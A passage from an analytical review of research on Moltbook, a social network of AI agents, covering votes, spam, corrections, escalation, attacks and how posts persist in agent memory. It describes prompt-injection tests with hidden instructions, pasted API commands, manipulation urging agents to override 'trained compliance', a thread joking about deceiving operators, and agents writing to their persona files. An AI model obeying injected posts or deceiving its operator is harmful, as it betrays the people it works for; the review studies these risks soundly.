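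- Long discussions might be arguments, which attract replies without approval. Words of disagreement do become more common as discussions grow, but words of agreement increase faster.

Repeated commenting might explain part of the gap. An agent that comments ten times on a post adds ten comments but presumably no more than one vote. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that one agent other than the author often wrote most of a thread. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia excluded posts that a few accounts had flooded, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

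### Whether upvotes change what agents do

Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, conclude that agents respond strongly to social rewards. They merged ten public datasets covering 148,335 agents, about a million posts and three million comments from 27 January to 28 February. For each of about 45,000 agents, they found the post with the most upvotes and calculated

share after the peak = posts after the top post ÷ all the agent's posts

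They interpret a share above 50% as a sign that upvotes encouraged the agent to post more. When they sorted agents by karma, the average share fell from about 60% among those with the most karma to about 35% among those with 5 karma. The average was too erratic to interpret for agents with less than 5 karma.

This measure doesn't isolate the effect of upvotes. If votes had no effect and an agent's top post were equally likely to be any of its *n* posts, an average of (*n* − 1)/2 posts would follow it, so the expected share would be (*n* − 1)/(2*n*). That is 25% for an agent with two posts and 43% for one with seven, and it approaches 50% for very active agents. The 35% is what one would expect from agents with three or four posts that ignored their votes.

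Something else must explain the 60%, possibly the timing of the site's boom. According to Chen and colleagues, the average post received 31.7 comments up to 6 February, 8.3 over the next three days and 1.7 in the week after that. If upvotes fell in a similar way, an agent that joined early probably had its most popular post early too, before it had done most of its posting.

Feng and colleagues also found that agents moved away from their personas after a success. They used embeddings to compare the posts of 9,214 agents with the agents' profile descriptions. For 71% of the agents, posts were less similar to the description after the top post than before it, and average similarity fell from 0.345 to 0.256. But in a separate analysis of agents active for at least a week, similarity fell regardless of votes, from an average of 0.509 on the first day to 0.476 by the seventh. By then, agents'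 posts were about as similar to a random agent's description (a median of 0.491) as to their own. That median is higher than both averages in the first analysis, so the two analyses seem to use different scales.

An agent can show this drift without any reward. A newcomer that introduces itself and then writes about anything else will show it, and so will an account that posts normally and then starts sending token-minting messages. Those messages were 57.2% of all posts in the data, and Feng and colleagues don't describe removing them from this analysis. The profile description is also a public tagline, separate from SOUL.md, so an agent can drift from it while closely following its actual persona file.

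The socialization study by Li, Li and Zhou is better evidence because it used shuffled scores as a control, and it found no sign that votes changed what agents wrote next. But the two studies measured different things, and upvotes could make an agent post more often without changing what it writes about. An experiment could settle this by giving upvotes to randomly chosen posts and tracking their authors' later posts. Zerhoudi and colleagues cite an experiment of this kind on a human platform, in which one added upvote made further upvotes 32% more likely.

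*MoltNet* relies on earlier psychology research for most of its comparisons with people, but it measured emotion directly on both Moltbook and Reddit. A language model labelled more of the agents' writing as joyful or trusting and more of the people's as angry. Open hostility toward another participant was about equally common in posts on the two sites, but much rarer in agents' comments than in people's. Most hostile comments on Moltbook got no reply, and most replies to the rest were neutral. *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha, 2026) examined about 2.9 million posts and found that negative posts received many more replies than others, but that these replies were also mostly neutral. An agent that complains can therefore expect attention, but not much support or opposition.

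### What the feed selects

Votes also affect what agents read, since Moltbook can rank the feed by score. A post with early upvotes ranks higher, so more agents see it and can vote for it. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that posts by agents with more than 1,000 karma nearly always drew a response, whereas 59.6% of all posts received no comment.

Li, Han and Zhang (2026), in *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?*, tested whether agents have tastes that a feed could cater to. They compared nine recommendation methods on data up to 30 March. Each method used nine weeks of activity to pick ten submolts that an agent had not yet used. The researchers then checked how many of the submolts the agent first used in the tenth week were on the list.

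Listing the most popular submolts found 2.3% of them. A method based on which submolts tend to share the same agents found 2.4%, which was not a statistically significant improvement. A method that learned a taste profile for each agent found 1.5%, and using the agents' own descriptions found only 0.1%. More history didn't help the taste profiles. For agents with at least 100 posts and comments, they did worse than every other method tested.

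These results suggest that agents go where others are already active, which would help a habit spread if agents imitate what they read. But some of this popularity comes from the site's design. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia note that every new agent joins the same five featured submolts by default. Li, Han and Zhang tested their methods on past records rather than Moltbook's live feed, and had no data on which posts an agent saw without responding.

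Weighting each submolt by its posts' karma more than doubled the success of the popularity list, to 5.3%. Karma may help because it filters out spam, which adds many posts but few votes. The improvement doesn't show that agents seek out karma.

### Templates and complaints about spam

*MoltNet* makes the most explicit claim that Moltbook's communities have norms. Feng and colleagues took the 189 submolts with at least 100 posts and used a program to group each submolt's posts by meaning, without setting the number of groups in advance. They then used a language model to classify whether the ten posts nearest the centre of each group followed a clear norm. The model classified 406 of the 861 groups as following one, and 130 of the 189 submolts had at least one such group.

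The researchers validated the judge on token-minting messages, whose fixed format a simple text search can identify. When the judge described a group as token-minting, nearly all its posts had that format. In other groups, almost none did. This is a very easy test because it shows only that the judge recognises the most rigid template on the site. Posts near the centre of a group are also alike by construction, and one account with a script can fill a whole group. The method therefore finds shared or repeated forms, but it can't show that agents expect them of one another.

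Feng and colleagues looked for enforcement in how agents responded to the same token-minting messages. They collected 886 distinct posts that discussed minting in ordinary language, all from submolts not devoted to cryptocurrency. Agents objected to minting in 305 of these posts, and one complained that "my feed is 90% JSON blobs". Agents complained in 21 of the 30 submolts that had both the messages and some discussion of them, and in 30 of the 60 where the messages had not appeared.

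Some agents noticed the pattern of token-minting messages and objected to it, but there was about one complaint for every 2,000 of these messages. The complaints were posts addressed to the community in general, not replies to the accounts responsible. A script that only sends messages would not have read them.

Agents also criticised generic writing. Chen and colleagues report that agents coined the insult "LinkedIn Molty" for it, and that a post titled "Moltbook is Broken (And We're Pretending It's Not)" got 728 upvotes and 4,440 comments. The researchers call this organic norm enforcement, but they didn't measure whether generic writing became less common afterwards.

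### What the site's own rules changed

Deletions by Moltbook's staff reduced the spam far more effectively than the complaints did. Chen and colleagues found that by 16 February the staff had deleted 89% of the posts from 9 February, the worst day. Spam's share of the visible posts from 7 to 9 February fell from 62.6% to 1.0%. Comments per post kept falling despite the deletions.

Zerhoudi and colleagues compared activity in the seven days before and after each of several changes to the site's rules and instructions. For the last change, they had only four days of data afterwards.

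| Change in 2026 | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 February: caps on newcomers | posts and comments per newcomer on the first day | 32.9 | 4.0 |
| 14 February: instruction against cryptocurrency promotion in m/general | cryptocurrency posts a day in m/general | 24,055 | 4,167 |
| 25 February: puzzle before posting, looser advice on following | posts a day | 12,176 | 31,629 |
| About 1 March: new checklist | posts a day | 33,868 | 17,616 |

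They conclude that hard constraints work and soft guidance doesn't. The table is less clear evidence for this than it seems. Newcomers posted about as much after 8 February as before, so nearly all of the drop was in comments, which fell from about 29 per newcomer to 0.4. The cap still allowed 20 comments, so it probably wasn't the only cause. The token-minting flood began that same week and the number of newcomers nearly tripled, and accounts that only mint tokens don't comment. Newcomers also averaged 3.57 posts on their first day despite a limit of three, which suggests that Moltbook didn't enforce the cap on everyone.

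The other changes also had mixed results. Cryptocurrency's share of m/general fell only from 40.5% to 35.7% in the week after the instruction, because other posts also became rarer. After the puzzle appeared, the share of posts marked as spam rose from 8.3% to 15.6%. The March checklist included a step to upvote everything the agent enjoyed. Afterward, the share of comments with an upvote rose from 4.4% to 4.8%, while the share of posts with an upvote fell slightly. Although four days is a short time, this is weak support for the idea that agents vote once voting is a step in the checklist.

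### Warnings about risky instructions

Agents on Moltbook often tell one another to run commands or install software, which could do real damage. Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, asked whether other agents warn against such posts. They analysed 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments by 14,490 agents, and scored each post by counting words and phrases from a list:

risk score = instruction words ÷ all words

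The list includes "do", "use", "run", "should" and "how to". The 7,173 posts (18.4%) that scored above zero counted as action-inducing. The score measures whether a post contains instructions, not whether they are dangerous. For example, "You should read more poetry" and "what do you dream about?" both count because they contain "should" and "do".

Manik and Wang also sorted the comments by keyword. They counted a comment as norm enforcement if it contained a phrase such as "unsafe", "risky" or "don't do this". Most comments were neutral, endorsements outnumbered warnings, and toxic replies were rare. Action-inducing posts received a higher proportion of warnings than other posts and slightly fewer endorsements. They call the difference significant, but they show the proportions only in a chart and describe no statistical test.

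Some of these warnings may not be corrections. A post that says "do not install unsigned skills" is action-inducing by this definition, and the reply "agreed, that's unsafe" counts as norm enforcement even though the two agents agree. Posts about security probably contain many instructions and attract many comments about risk.

Even real warnings may come from the models' training to caution people about dangerous commands, rather than from anything the agents learned on Moltbook. A researcher could test this by showing the same posts to the same models outside Moltbook. If they warned just as often, there would be no reason to think they had learned the habit from other agents. Manik and Wang did not make this comparison, and they acknowledge having no data on whether any agent followed the instructions.

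### Whether a challenged agent comes back

A correction can work only if the agent reads it. In *Agents Repair — or Just Reply?*, Zhang, Chu and colleagues (2026) compared what happened after a challenge in five Moltbook submolts and five similar Reddit communities, such as m/philosophy and r/philosophy. They defined a challenge as a reply that disputes a comment's accuracy, evidence, meaning or appropriateness, and searched for them using phrases such as "source?" and "that's wrong". The Moltbook data end on 17 February.

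| After a challenge | Reddit | Moltbook |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone replied to it | 58.8% | 1.8% |
| The challenged author returned | 40.9% | 1.2% |
| The exchange continued for several turns | 38.5% | 0.09% |
| The author returned and resolved the issue, as judged by GPT-5.4 | 34.4% | 0.4% |

The last figure for Moltbook represents four cases out of 1,005. Only 22% of the challenges that the phrase search found on Moltbook were real, compared with 66% on Reddit. Correcting for this cuts the gap in replies from about 33-fold to 11-fold. The gap remained when the researchers used only data from each Reddit community's first six months, so Moltbook's youth doesn't explain it.

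The search covered only replies to comments, so it missed criticism aimed directly at a post. But few post authors ever comment in their own threads, so they probably rarely respond to that criticism either.

Zhang, Chu and colleagues then tested whether the models could respond. They gave four models a challenge and varied whether the model could see the challenge's text, whether it received a notification and whether it had more than one turn. GPT-5.4 used phrases such as "you're right" or "to clarify" in 40.9% of its replies when it could see the challenge and in 7.8% when it couldn't. The figure was 7.3% when the researchers replaced the challenge with a comment of the same length on a related topic that didn't dispute anything. Much of the failure on Moltbook therefore seems to come from agents not seeing the criticism.

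Moltbook's March checklist, which put replies to an agent's own posts first, could have changed this, but there was no early sign of improvement. The share of threads in which the author took part went from 13.1% to 12.7% in the first four days. Over the longer period, discussions did include some back-and-forth. In De Marzo, Marin and Garcia's data up to October, only 13.2% of discussions with at least 25 comments consisted entirely of direct replies to the post.

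An agent that replies "you're right" may still do the same thing on its next visit. None of these studies checked whether corrected agents changed their later posts, so the third test for a norm remains unmet. The clearest changes in behaviour followed actions by Moltbook's staff, not by other agents.

Some operators also have good reason to stop their agents from accepting correction. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) gives the rules for a cautious agent called SENTINEL, which must disengage if another agent challenges it, do nothing when in doubt, and never follow instructions in other agents' posts. These rules should make SENTINEL harder to manipulate, but they would also make it ignore a justified warning, because it has to disengage before it finds out whether the other agent is right.

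## How agents misread one another and how threads escalate

An agent's reply to a post depends on what kind of text it takes the post to be. It might mistake a joke for a report, or an advertisement for a call to revolt, and reply accordingly. Such mistakes are easy to make on Moltbook because an agent can see a post's text, author and score but not the prompt that led to it.

Misreadings could also make threads escalate, if agents take one another's boasts seriously and answer with bigger ones. This would be good evidence that agents influence one another, because each post would depend on the one before it. Moltbook quickly became known for posts featuring kings, manifestos and calls to purge humanity, but the evidence that agents provoked one another into writing them is weak, and most of the votes on the best-known posts were probably fake.

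### Agents that write as if they were human

People on forums often mention their own lives, and a model that imitates them closely may claim experiences it never had. Scott Alexander's favourite example on Astral Codex Ten is an agent that wrote "Rereading Accelerando as an AI is different", referring to Charles Stross's science fiction novel. Alexander asked what the agent had been when it last read the book. Other agents wrote "we" when they meant humanity, for example when discussing what would happen if AI took over "our" productive labour. Alexander doesn't say whether any agent pointed out these slips.

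Agents sometimes treat such claims as shared experience. *Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026), a close reading of the site's first twelve days, describes a post in which an agent called DuckBot said a day of chatting had left it exhausted. Another agent, Dominus, replied that it had "just had the same experience" after reading many posts, though it couldn't tell whether the feeling was genuine or only pattern-matching. The complaint might have had some basis, since a long session can fill a model's context window and make it perform worse. But in the passages Lewis quotes, neither agent mentioned a full context window or an error. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026) attributes agents' talk of distress more simply to their human training data.

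Words for humans can also be ambiguous on an agents' forum. *How Agents Represent Humans* (Xu, Wu and Chang, 2026) found that "people" often means other agents, as in "the right people are posting real things", and had to exclude sentences that mentioned only "people" from its analysis of what agents write about humans. An agent reading such a sentence also has to work out which meaning is intended, although no study documents a thread in which this caused a misunderstanding.

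Agents also read their own situation into largely unrelated subjects. *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026) compared 485 Moltbook threads with Reddit discussions in the same four broad subject areas. People's comments responded to particular cultural or personal situations, while agents often turned the discussion to AI identity or meaning. The threads weren't matched one to one, so some of the Moltbook posts may have prompted such replies.

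### Jokes and false claims

Xu and colleagues reproduce a thread that began with an agent boasting about its Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer. The agent said it ran the fan at full speed whenever its human walked into the room, so that the human would think it was working hard. It asked whether it was the only one "gaslighting my owner with fan noise". One commenter called this genius, and another said it would add this to its own tricks. A third claimed to pause before answering complex requests because instant replies "feel cheap".

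Xu and colleagues count this thread among posts that treat people as operators to be manipulated, but the post reads like a joke, and the replies may be jokes too. A language model can't delay its answer unless its software gives it a way to wait, and nobody checked whether the third agent had one. The agents in the thread build on a comic idea, but nothing in it shows that any of them deceived an operator.

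On 4 February, an account called SHAKEAI falsely announced that the prominent agent eudaemon_0 had "integrated the SHAKEAI Constitutional Core". Six minutes later, eudaemon_0 denied it and told readers to check a post's author before trusting the content. Lewis attributes the quick response to eudaemon_0's habit of surveying the feed for a regular digest, but doesn't report whether any agent had believed the claim.

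Checking who wrote a post doesn't always help. Astral Codex Ten reported that a person got a fake Grok account verified through the real Grok's account on X. Agents can also be too sceptical, as when some wrongly doubted the agent Emma's story about its operator.

Agents lose track of sources even when nobody is trying to mislead them. AI-Noon, the agent that reminds a family of prayer times, introduced Moltbook to the *isnād*, the chain of narrators by which Islamic scholars judge whether a saying of the Prophet is authentic. eudaemon_0 then applied the idea to checking who had written and audited a piece of software. By 8 February, other accounts had used the word in 4,618 posts and comments. Lewis found that 69% of these named neither agent, 1,431 named eudaemon_0, and only 34 named AI-Noon.

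This is also some of the best evidence that Moltbook's agents pick up language from one another. Few agents would independently apply a term from hadith scholarship to software security, whereas many might independently complain about losing their memory. Lewis counted posts and comments, though, so a few prolific accounts could have written many of them.

### Posts read as instructions

Prompt injection exploits the fact that posts reach the model together with the operator's messages. An attacker places text where an agent will read it, hoping the model will follow it as an instruction. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) describes a harmless test of this on Moltbook. A post contained hidden text asking any agent that read it to reply with the word "PINEAPPLE" and its username. Such a reply would be fairly good evidence that an agent had obeyed a stranger's post. The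 paper doesn't report how many agents replied this way.

Other posters wanted votes and followers. In *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem*, Riegler and Gautam (2026) found instructions aimed at agents in 506 of 19,802 posts from 28 to 31 January, but they did not measure how many agents complied.

Agents sometimes acted on what they read. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander described an agent that offered others about a dollar in cryptocurrency to review its operator's product and post about it. A few accepted, and at least one seems to have been paid. Those agents correctly understood the post as an offer from a stranger. None of these studies documents a Moltbook agent mistaking a post for its operator's order and carrying it out.

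### What agents write about people in general

Agents write about humans as a group as well as about their own operators. Xu and colleagues searched more than a million posts, collected up to 9 April, for sentences phrased as generalisations about humans, such as "humans are..." or "why do humans always...". Removing advertising and cryptocurrency posts left 17,343 sentences. They then used GPT-5.1 to classify whether each one made a general claim about humans and, if so, what was being judged and whether the judgment was negative.

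About 63% of the sentences made such a claim. Slightly more than half of these described people without judging them on any of the study's four dimensions, for example by saying that humans have debated consciousness for millennia. The other 5,248 did judge them:

| What the sentence judges | Share of all judgments | Negative | Positive | Recurring complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 68.5% | 53.4% | 9.6% | people can't notice, understand or check things at machine speed |
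| Autonomy | 13.2% | 8.2% | 1.5% | people are predictable but believe they are free |
| Morality | 9.2% | 7.0% | 1.8% | people demand values they don't live by |
| Friendliness | 9.1% | 4.5% | 2.9% | people want service but give no care or trust in return |

The percentages in the table are shares of the 5,248 judgments, about 73% of which were negative. But the sentences come from at most about 1% of Moltbook's posts, so the typical post contains no stereotype of this kind. The search will have missed generalisations worded in other ways.

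The coding is fairly reliable. On a sample of 280 sentences, GPT-5.1 agreed with the majority of three human annotators 90% of the time on whether a sentence generalised about humans, and 76% of the time on what was being judged. The generalisations came from many authors. The ten most prolific wrote 14.3% of them, a much lower concentration than Cha and Kim found for posts in which an agent speaks for agents as a group.

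A negative generalisation about people can be accurate, and the coding does not test for accuracy. "Humans are surprisingly bad at source memory" counts as a negative stereotype about competence, but people do often forget where they learned something. To show that stereotypes lead agents to misjudge people, researchers would have to compare what an agent says about its operator with what the operator did. Xu and colleagues did not have that information.

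The researchers checked whether hostile vocabulary passes from post to reply. Of 36 posts that used labels such as "meatbags" and received comments, 11 had a comment that repeated the label or a variant of it. Five of the commenters who did so had never used such a label before. This suggests that hostile vocabulary may spread between agents, but a model often reuses words from the text it is answering. The researchers did not check whether these agents used the words again elsewhere.

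In one of their examples, a post complains that "wetware worship", meaning deference to human brains, is holding agents back. Its parts are labelled "Provocation", "Lore" and "Engagement hook", which the agent seems to have copied from an instruction template. A trading bot agreed that human validation was a bottleneck. Another agent suggested that the problem might be unclear expectations instead of biology, and a third summarised the post as a log entry about a complaint from a "user".

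### How escalation would work

In principle, escalation on Moltbook needs four steps. First, a striking post attracts votes and comments. Second, the feed ranks it higher, so more agents read it. Third, some of those agents write in the same style. Fourth, the next author has to go further to stand out.

Reasonable evidence supports the first step. Li, Ma and colleagues cite a finding that the top tenth of posts received 96.64% of all upvotes, and Ben chaabane and colleagues found that negative posts draw more replies. The second step follows from how score-sorted feeds work, although nobody has measured which agents saw a given post.

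Some threads show the third step. In one that Xu and colleagues reproduce, an agent declares that it is "no longer your mirror" and calls its safety training a lobotomy. A second agent replies on behalf of a union of agents that demands "the Right to Idle and Token Parity", and a third writes "Break the chains". The replies adopt the language of liberation, but the union's demand for rest breaks is milder than the post it answers. The researchers looked for hostile posts and then for comments supporting them, so these examples can't show how agents usually respond.

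The fourth step has the least support. To support it, a study would have to show that agents who saw an extreme post later wrote something more extreme than they otherwise would have. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026), for example, measured how common persuasive posts were but left for future work the question of how they spread over time and through replies.

### The king and his coin

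The rise of an account called Shellraiser seems to show all four steps. In Moltbook's first days, Shellraiser declared itself king. Its post got 316,416 upvotes, by far the most on the site, and Shellraiser passed eudaemon_0 and others to top the leaderboard. The post would have been prominent in any feed sorted by score.

The votes almost certainly didn't come from hundreds of thousands of agents. Astral Codex Ten concluded that Shellraiser's operator had found a way to produce unlimited karma. Another account later described a flaw that let someone cast many votes at once. Riegler and Gautam, who recorded 315,446 upvotes for the post, also raised the possibility of vote manipulation. The feed may have shown the post to many agents, but the post's rise doesn't show that they liked it.

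Other posts about rulers did attract discussion. In a sample of 4,943 posts with more than 50 comments, 10a Labs' *When Agents Talk* (2026) identified a group of 12 about kingdoms and power struggles, which averaged 1,222 comments, and another group of 12 about empires and manifestos. Together, the two groups make up about one in 200 of the sampled posts, and the study doesn't report whether their authors had read Shellraiser's post. A few accounts that commented in bulk may also have written many of the comments.

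A post promoting a Shellraiser cryptocurrency then got 87,674 upvotes. The coin had a listed value of $4.35 million when Alexander wrote, a figure he assumed was fake. He was sure that a person had organized the campaign and thought it showed nothing about how agents behave.

An account called Shipyard used a similar combination. According to Riegler and Gautam, its post "We Did Not Come Here to Obey" got 64,043 upvotes, and its token launch, advertised with "No VCs. No presale. No permission.", got 100,397. The language of liberation was useful for selling a token that supposedly needed nobody's approval. In both cases the rhetoric may have become more dramatic because a seller wanted attention, not because agents were trying to outdo one another.

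Vote counts for other extreme posts are just as unreliable. Riegler and Gautam list a manifesto calling for the "total purge" of humanity with 65,306 upvotes. Zhang, Mei and colleagues, who used the same archive, give the post a score of 190. The archive may have recorded the score at different times, or Moltbook may have removed votes. By March, vote totals in the tens of thousands no longer appeared in Zerhoudi and colleagues' data.

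Movements could also look larger than they were. Riegler and Gautam describe a submolt, m/thecoalition, where 84 agents wrote 110 posts. One leading member announced an "Efficiency Purge" that 94% of agents would not survive. Zhang, Mei and colleagues found 141 accounts whose names all began with "coalition_node_" followed by a number, which suggests a single operator. The overlap between these accounts and the 84 agents is unknown, but a new agent reading the submolt could easily have mistaken one operator's accounts for many independent members.

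### How common attacks and manipulation were

*Agents in the Wild* is the main source for the claim that Moltbook rewards manipulation. It covers 27,269 agents, 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments over the nine days up to 5 February. The researchers searched for text patterns typical of attacks and found 15,915 instances. Social engineering, which works through persuasion instead of a technical flaw, made up 31.9% of them, and prompt injection made up 3.7%.

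The paper says that social engineering "far outperforms" prompt injection, but these percentages measure only how often each was attempted. They also leave out the largest category, the 61.5% of attacks that were commands for Moltbook's API, pasted into posts and comments so that other agents might run them. These work much like prompt injection, and together the two make up 65.2% of attacks, about twice the share of social engineering.

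The finding that attacks receive six times the engagement is weaker still. It rests on average scores of 309.3 for attack posts and 51.3 for normal posts. The site's four highest-scoring posts, with titles such as "NUCLEAR WAR" and "Awakening to Autonomy", had between 585,886 and 730,718 points. Three came from EnronEnjoyer, SlimeZone and MilkMan, accounts in the comment farm that one script probably ran.

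Based on the paper's other figures, the average score for all posts was about 62, so roughly one post in 24 must have counted as an attack. Those 5,600 or so posts had a combined score of about 1.7 million. The four top posts alone total almost 2.8 million, so the attack-post average of 309.3 can't include all of them. If it includes just the top two, the remaining attack posts averaged about 49 points, slightly less than normal posts. The sixfold advantage may therefore come from two posts with fake votes.

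Attack posts had an average of 8.0 comments, compared with 3.8 for normal posts. Of the replies to attacks, 17.0% discussed them as philosophy, 7.5% warned against or reported them, and 4.9% went along with them. Zhang, Mei and colleagues infer that training models to be thoughtful also makes them vulnerable, because they treat an attack as an interesting idea. But an agent can discuss an idea in order to reject it. Scripts probably also posted some of the philosophical replies, since more than half of all comments were exact duplicates, and one contemplative text from an account called botcrong appeared 10,637 times.

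Open hostility to people was rare even in this data. A keyword search found 13,644 posts favourable to humans and 646 hostile to them. About 90% of posts were neither. Keyword searches can't reliably detect sarcasm, and the researchers say the hostile posts were often satirical. People may also have prompted many of the hostile posts, as with the religion of Crustafarianism.

10a Labs found much more manipulation. It used a language model to classify 228,684 posts from 28 January to 13 February and labelled 18.28% of them harmful. Most of these, 12.88% of all posts, were manipulative, a category that covered flattery, appeals to fear, demands for obedience and anti-human rhetoric. Only 1.48% were malicious, meaning scams, credential theft and similar attacks. A security expert reviewed the malicious posts by hand, but 10a Labs warns that the manipulative category may include too much. Without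 that category, the harmful share would be about 5.4%.

One person may have produced a large part of the harmful content. On 31 January, the accounts Hackerclaw and thehackerman published 7,179 posts, nearly 5,000 of them in one minute. Most carried a slogan that ended "No more humans". 10a Labs thinks one operator probably controlled both accounts. If the classifier labelled all these posts harmful, they made up about a sixth of all harmful posts.

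Riegler and Gautam also found manipulation concentrated in a few accounts. One account, named after Adolf Hitler, wrote 18 of the 21 comments that matched their patterns for manipulation. It told other agents that any hesitation they felt was "trained compliance" and urged them to act before it passed. In Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale*, Riegler says the agents behind this account and thehackerman "were instructed to have this behaviour". He and Gautam nevertheless conclude that such techniques are effective and scalable, but 21 comments can't establish that without evidence that any agent obeyed them.

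### The fall in sentiment

Simula, the Norwegian research institute where Riegler and Gautam work, reported that sentiment across Moltbook fell 43% within three days of launch, a figure that was widely reported. The researchers scored each post from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive) by averaging the results of two standard programs, TextBlob and VADER, which rely mainly on lists of positive and negative words.

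| Date (2026) | Average sentiment |
|---|---|
| 28 January | 0.454 |
| 29 January | 0.340 |
| 30 January | 0.266 |
| 31 January | 0.257 |

The fall from 0.454 to 0.257 is 43%, but this doesn't mean 43% fewer posts were positive. Over the whole period, 66.6% of posts were positive and 14.3% were negative. The fall had nearly stopped by the last day.

The first day is a poor baseline because so few agents had arrived. Lewis notes that a post from 20:34 UTC on 28 January was only the seventh on the site, so the day's average comes from a few hours of posts. Measured from 29 January, scores fell 24%. They also varied more by hour than by day, from 0.494 at 7 p.m. UTC to 0.173 at 9 p.m.

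Zhang, Mei and colleagues used the same archive but report a much steeper drop, from 0.62 to about 0.10 within 48 hours. They compare it to "Eternal September", the name users of Usenet, an early discussion network, gave to the influx of newcomers that began in 1993 and overwhelmed the network's customs. Riegler and Gautam likewise blame spam and bad actors.

Neither team followed the same agents over time, so the data don't show that any agent became more negative. A change in subject alone could explain the fall. Greetings are much more cheerful than posts about software faults, and they became a smaller part of the site as it grew. A word-based program will also score a calm post lower if it mentions errors or failed logins.

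### What kept threads from escalating

Short threads are the most obvious obstacle to escalation. In Zhang, Mei and colleagues' data, only 0.09% of comments were replies to replies or deeper. Two agents can't keep trying to outdo each other if neither answers a second time. An agent could still write a more extreme post of its own, so short threads limit arguments more than they limit competition for attention.

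Ben chaabane and colleagues found that replies tended to become more neutral further down a thread. A negative day on Moltbook also didn't affect the next day's posts more than it affected other posts on the same day. An escalating feud would produce the opposite pattern, but the analysis is descriptive and can't show why the tone changed.

Forgetting probably helped keep quarrels from continuing. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* argues that agents lack a lasting social memory and mostly respond to whatever is in front of them. OpenClaw agents can save notes, but one that saves nothing about a quarrel has to find it again in the feed to continue it. Many of the submolts where a quarrel might have continued were also short-lived, and the median submolt was active for 1.8 hours.

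Some agents tried to calm others down. When agents were "spiraling" about memory loss, one called Ronin reminded them that their files would survive after the context window closed. Lewis quotes this as an example of an agent reasoning correctly about its own software. It is unknown whether the other agents then stopped worrying, or whether the warnings that agents posted beneath attacks had any effect.

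Attacks fell from about 20% of the site's content on its second day to about 4% soon afterwards. The site was growing fast, so there may just have been more ordinary posts. The tone of agents' claims about people hardly changed over a longer period. In Xu and colleagues' data, which continue into April, between 40% and 46% of these claims were negative in each ten-day period. If agents had been pushing one another to more extreme views of humanity, that share would probably have risen.

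Operators may have mattered more than any of this. Zhang, Mei and colleagues found that activity peaked during North American and European business hours, which suggests that many agents depended on people being at their computers. An operator who set up a rebel king as a joke could lose interest after a weekend, and one who used the king to sell a coin no longer needed it after the sale. Researchers have not asked operators when or why they stopped.

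## How what agents read stays in their memory

An agent that stops visiting Moltbook may still use what it read there when it answers email or writes code for its operator. Reading a post doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers that its developer sets during training. Anything the agent remembers from the site must therefore be in text that its software sends to the model later. OpenClaw's documentation page *Memory architecture* calls this "no hidden state".

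Text an agent has read can stay in the current conversation, in memory files or in the persona file, SOUL.md. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) also counts skills among OpenClaw's lasting files. An agent that installs a skill because a post recommended it may keep a program as well as the opinion in the post.

### Three places where a post can stay

The conversation is the shortest-lived of these places. By default, heartbeat visits share it with the operator's chat, so if the agent reads at night that everyone has moved to a certain version of a program, and the operator asks in the morning which version to install, the model receives the post along with the question. After a session reset, the post no longer reaches the model this way. OpenClaw also replaces old material in long conversations with a summary, but the summary may keep the claim.

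A claim can outlast the session if the agent writes it to a memory file. The operator may ask for this, or the agent may do it unprompted, for example when it saves notes before OpenClaw summarises a conversation. According to OpenClaw's *Memory overview*, the software loads MEMORY.md at the start of later sessions. If the note doesn't record where the claim came from, the model can't tell whether it was in a stranger's post or the operator said it.

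This route ends when someone deletes or replaces the note. OpenClaw now has a "memory forget" command that removes entries it can trace to chosen sessions, but it leaves the original transcripts, some direct edits and any copies elsewhere. Even complete deletion may come too late, because the agent may already have used the note in other work. According to *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), no method yet guarantees that a deleted entry has no remaining influence.

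The persona file can have the broadest effect. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* includes the line "This file is yours to evolve" and an instruction to inform the user of any change. Suppose an agent reads a few posts arguing that agents give in too easily, and adds "don't back down" to SOUL.md. The model then receives that instruction in every normal session, whereas a memory note about the posts would matter only when the subject came up. The instruction may also make the agent more receptive to similar posts. It stays until the agent or the operator rewrites the file, and an operator who missed the notice has little reason to check.

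The matplotlib case involved a changed persona file, but nobody seems to have measured how often reading posts leads to such edits. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* kept SOUL.md frozen during its Moltbook study and left self-editing agents for future work.

### The heartbeat experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested the first two routes in *Mind Your HEARTBEAT!* (March 2026). They built MissClaw, an isolated copy of Moltbook, so that no live agent would see their false posts. Their five OpenClaw agents all ran on Claude Haiku 4.5 and differed only in persona (bold, cheerful, curious, wise or skeptical).

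The posts made false or misleading claims but gave the agents no instructions. Three recommended software versions with known security holes, three favoured the riskier of two fictional financial products, and three praised academic papers that don't exist. After an agent had read a post during a heartbeat, the researchers asked it an ordinary related question, such as which version to install. They counted the answer as a failure if the agent recommended the bad option without mentioning the risk, or cited the fake paper. They used a language model to grade the answers and checked a sample by hand.

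In the first study, the question came in the same session. The researchers varied whether a moderator or an ordinary account had written the post, and whether all the comments agreed or at least one expressed doubt. When a moderator had written the post and all the comments agreed, the bold agent failed in 61% of runs, the cheerful one in 58%, the curious and wise ones in 50%, and the skeptical one in 17%.

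Whether commenters all agreed with a post affected agents' failures more than the author's rank did. Agents still failed often when every commenter agreed with an ordinary account's post, but they failed much less often when commenters expressed doubt, even if the author was a moderator. The warnings that agents post on Moltbook might therefore protect other readers, although the authors they criticise hardly ever come back. However, agreement is easy to fake on a site where one operator can run many accounts.

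Giving the agents a web search tool only reduced the average failure rate across the five personas from 47% to 44%, because agents often didn't search or trusted the post anyway. The financial products were fictional, so a search could not have settled those cases.

The next two studies tested long-term memory. After reading the post, the agent did unrelated tasks. The researchers, playing the operator, then asked it more or less explicitly to save its memories, opened a new session and asked the question. In one study the agent went straight to the false post, and in the other it browsed a submolt where 19 of the 20 initial posts were harmless. Both studies used a moderator's post with unanimous comments. The table shows the results without web search.

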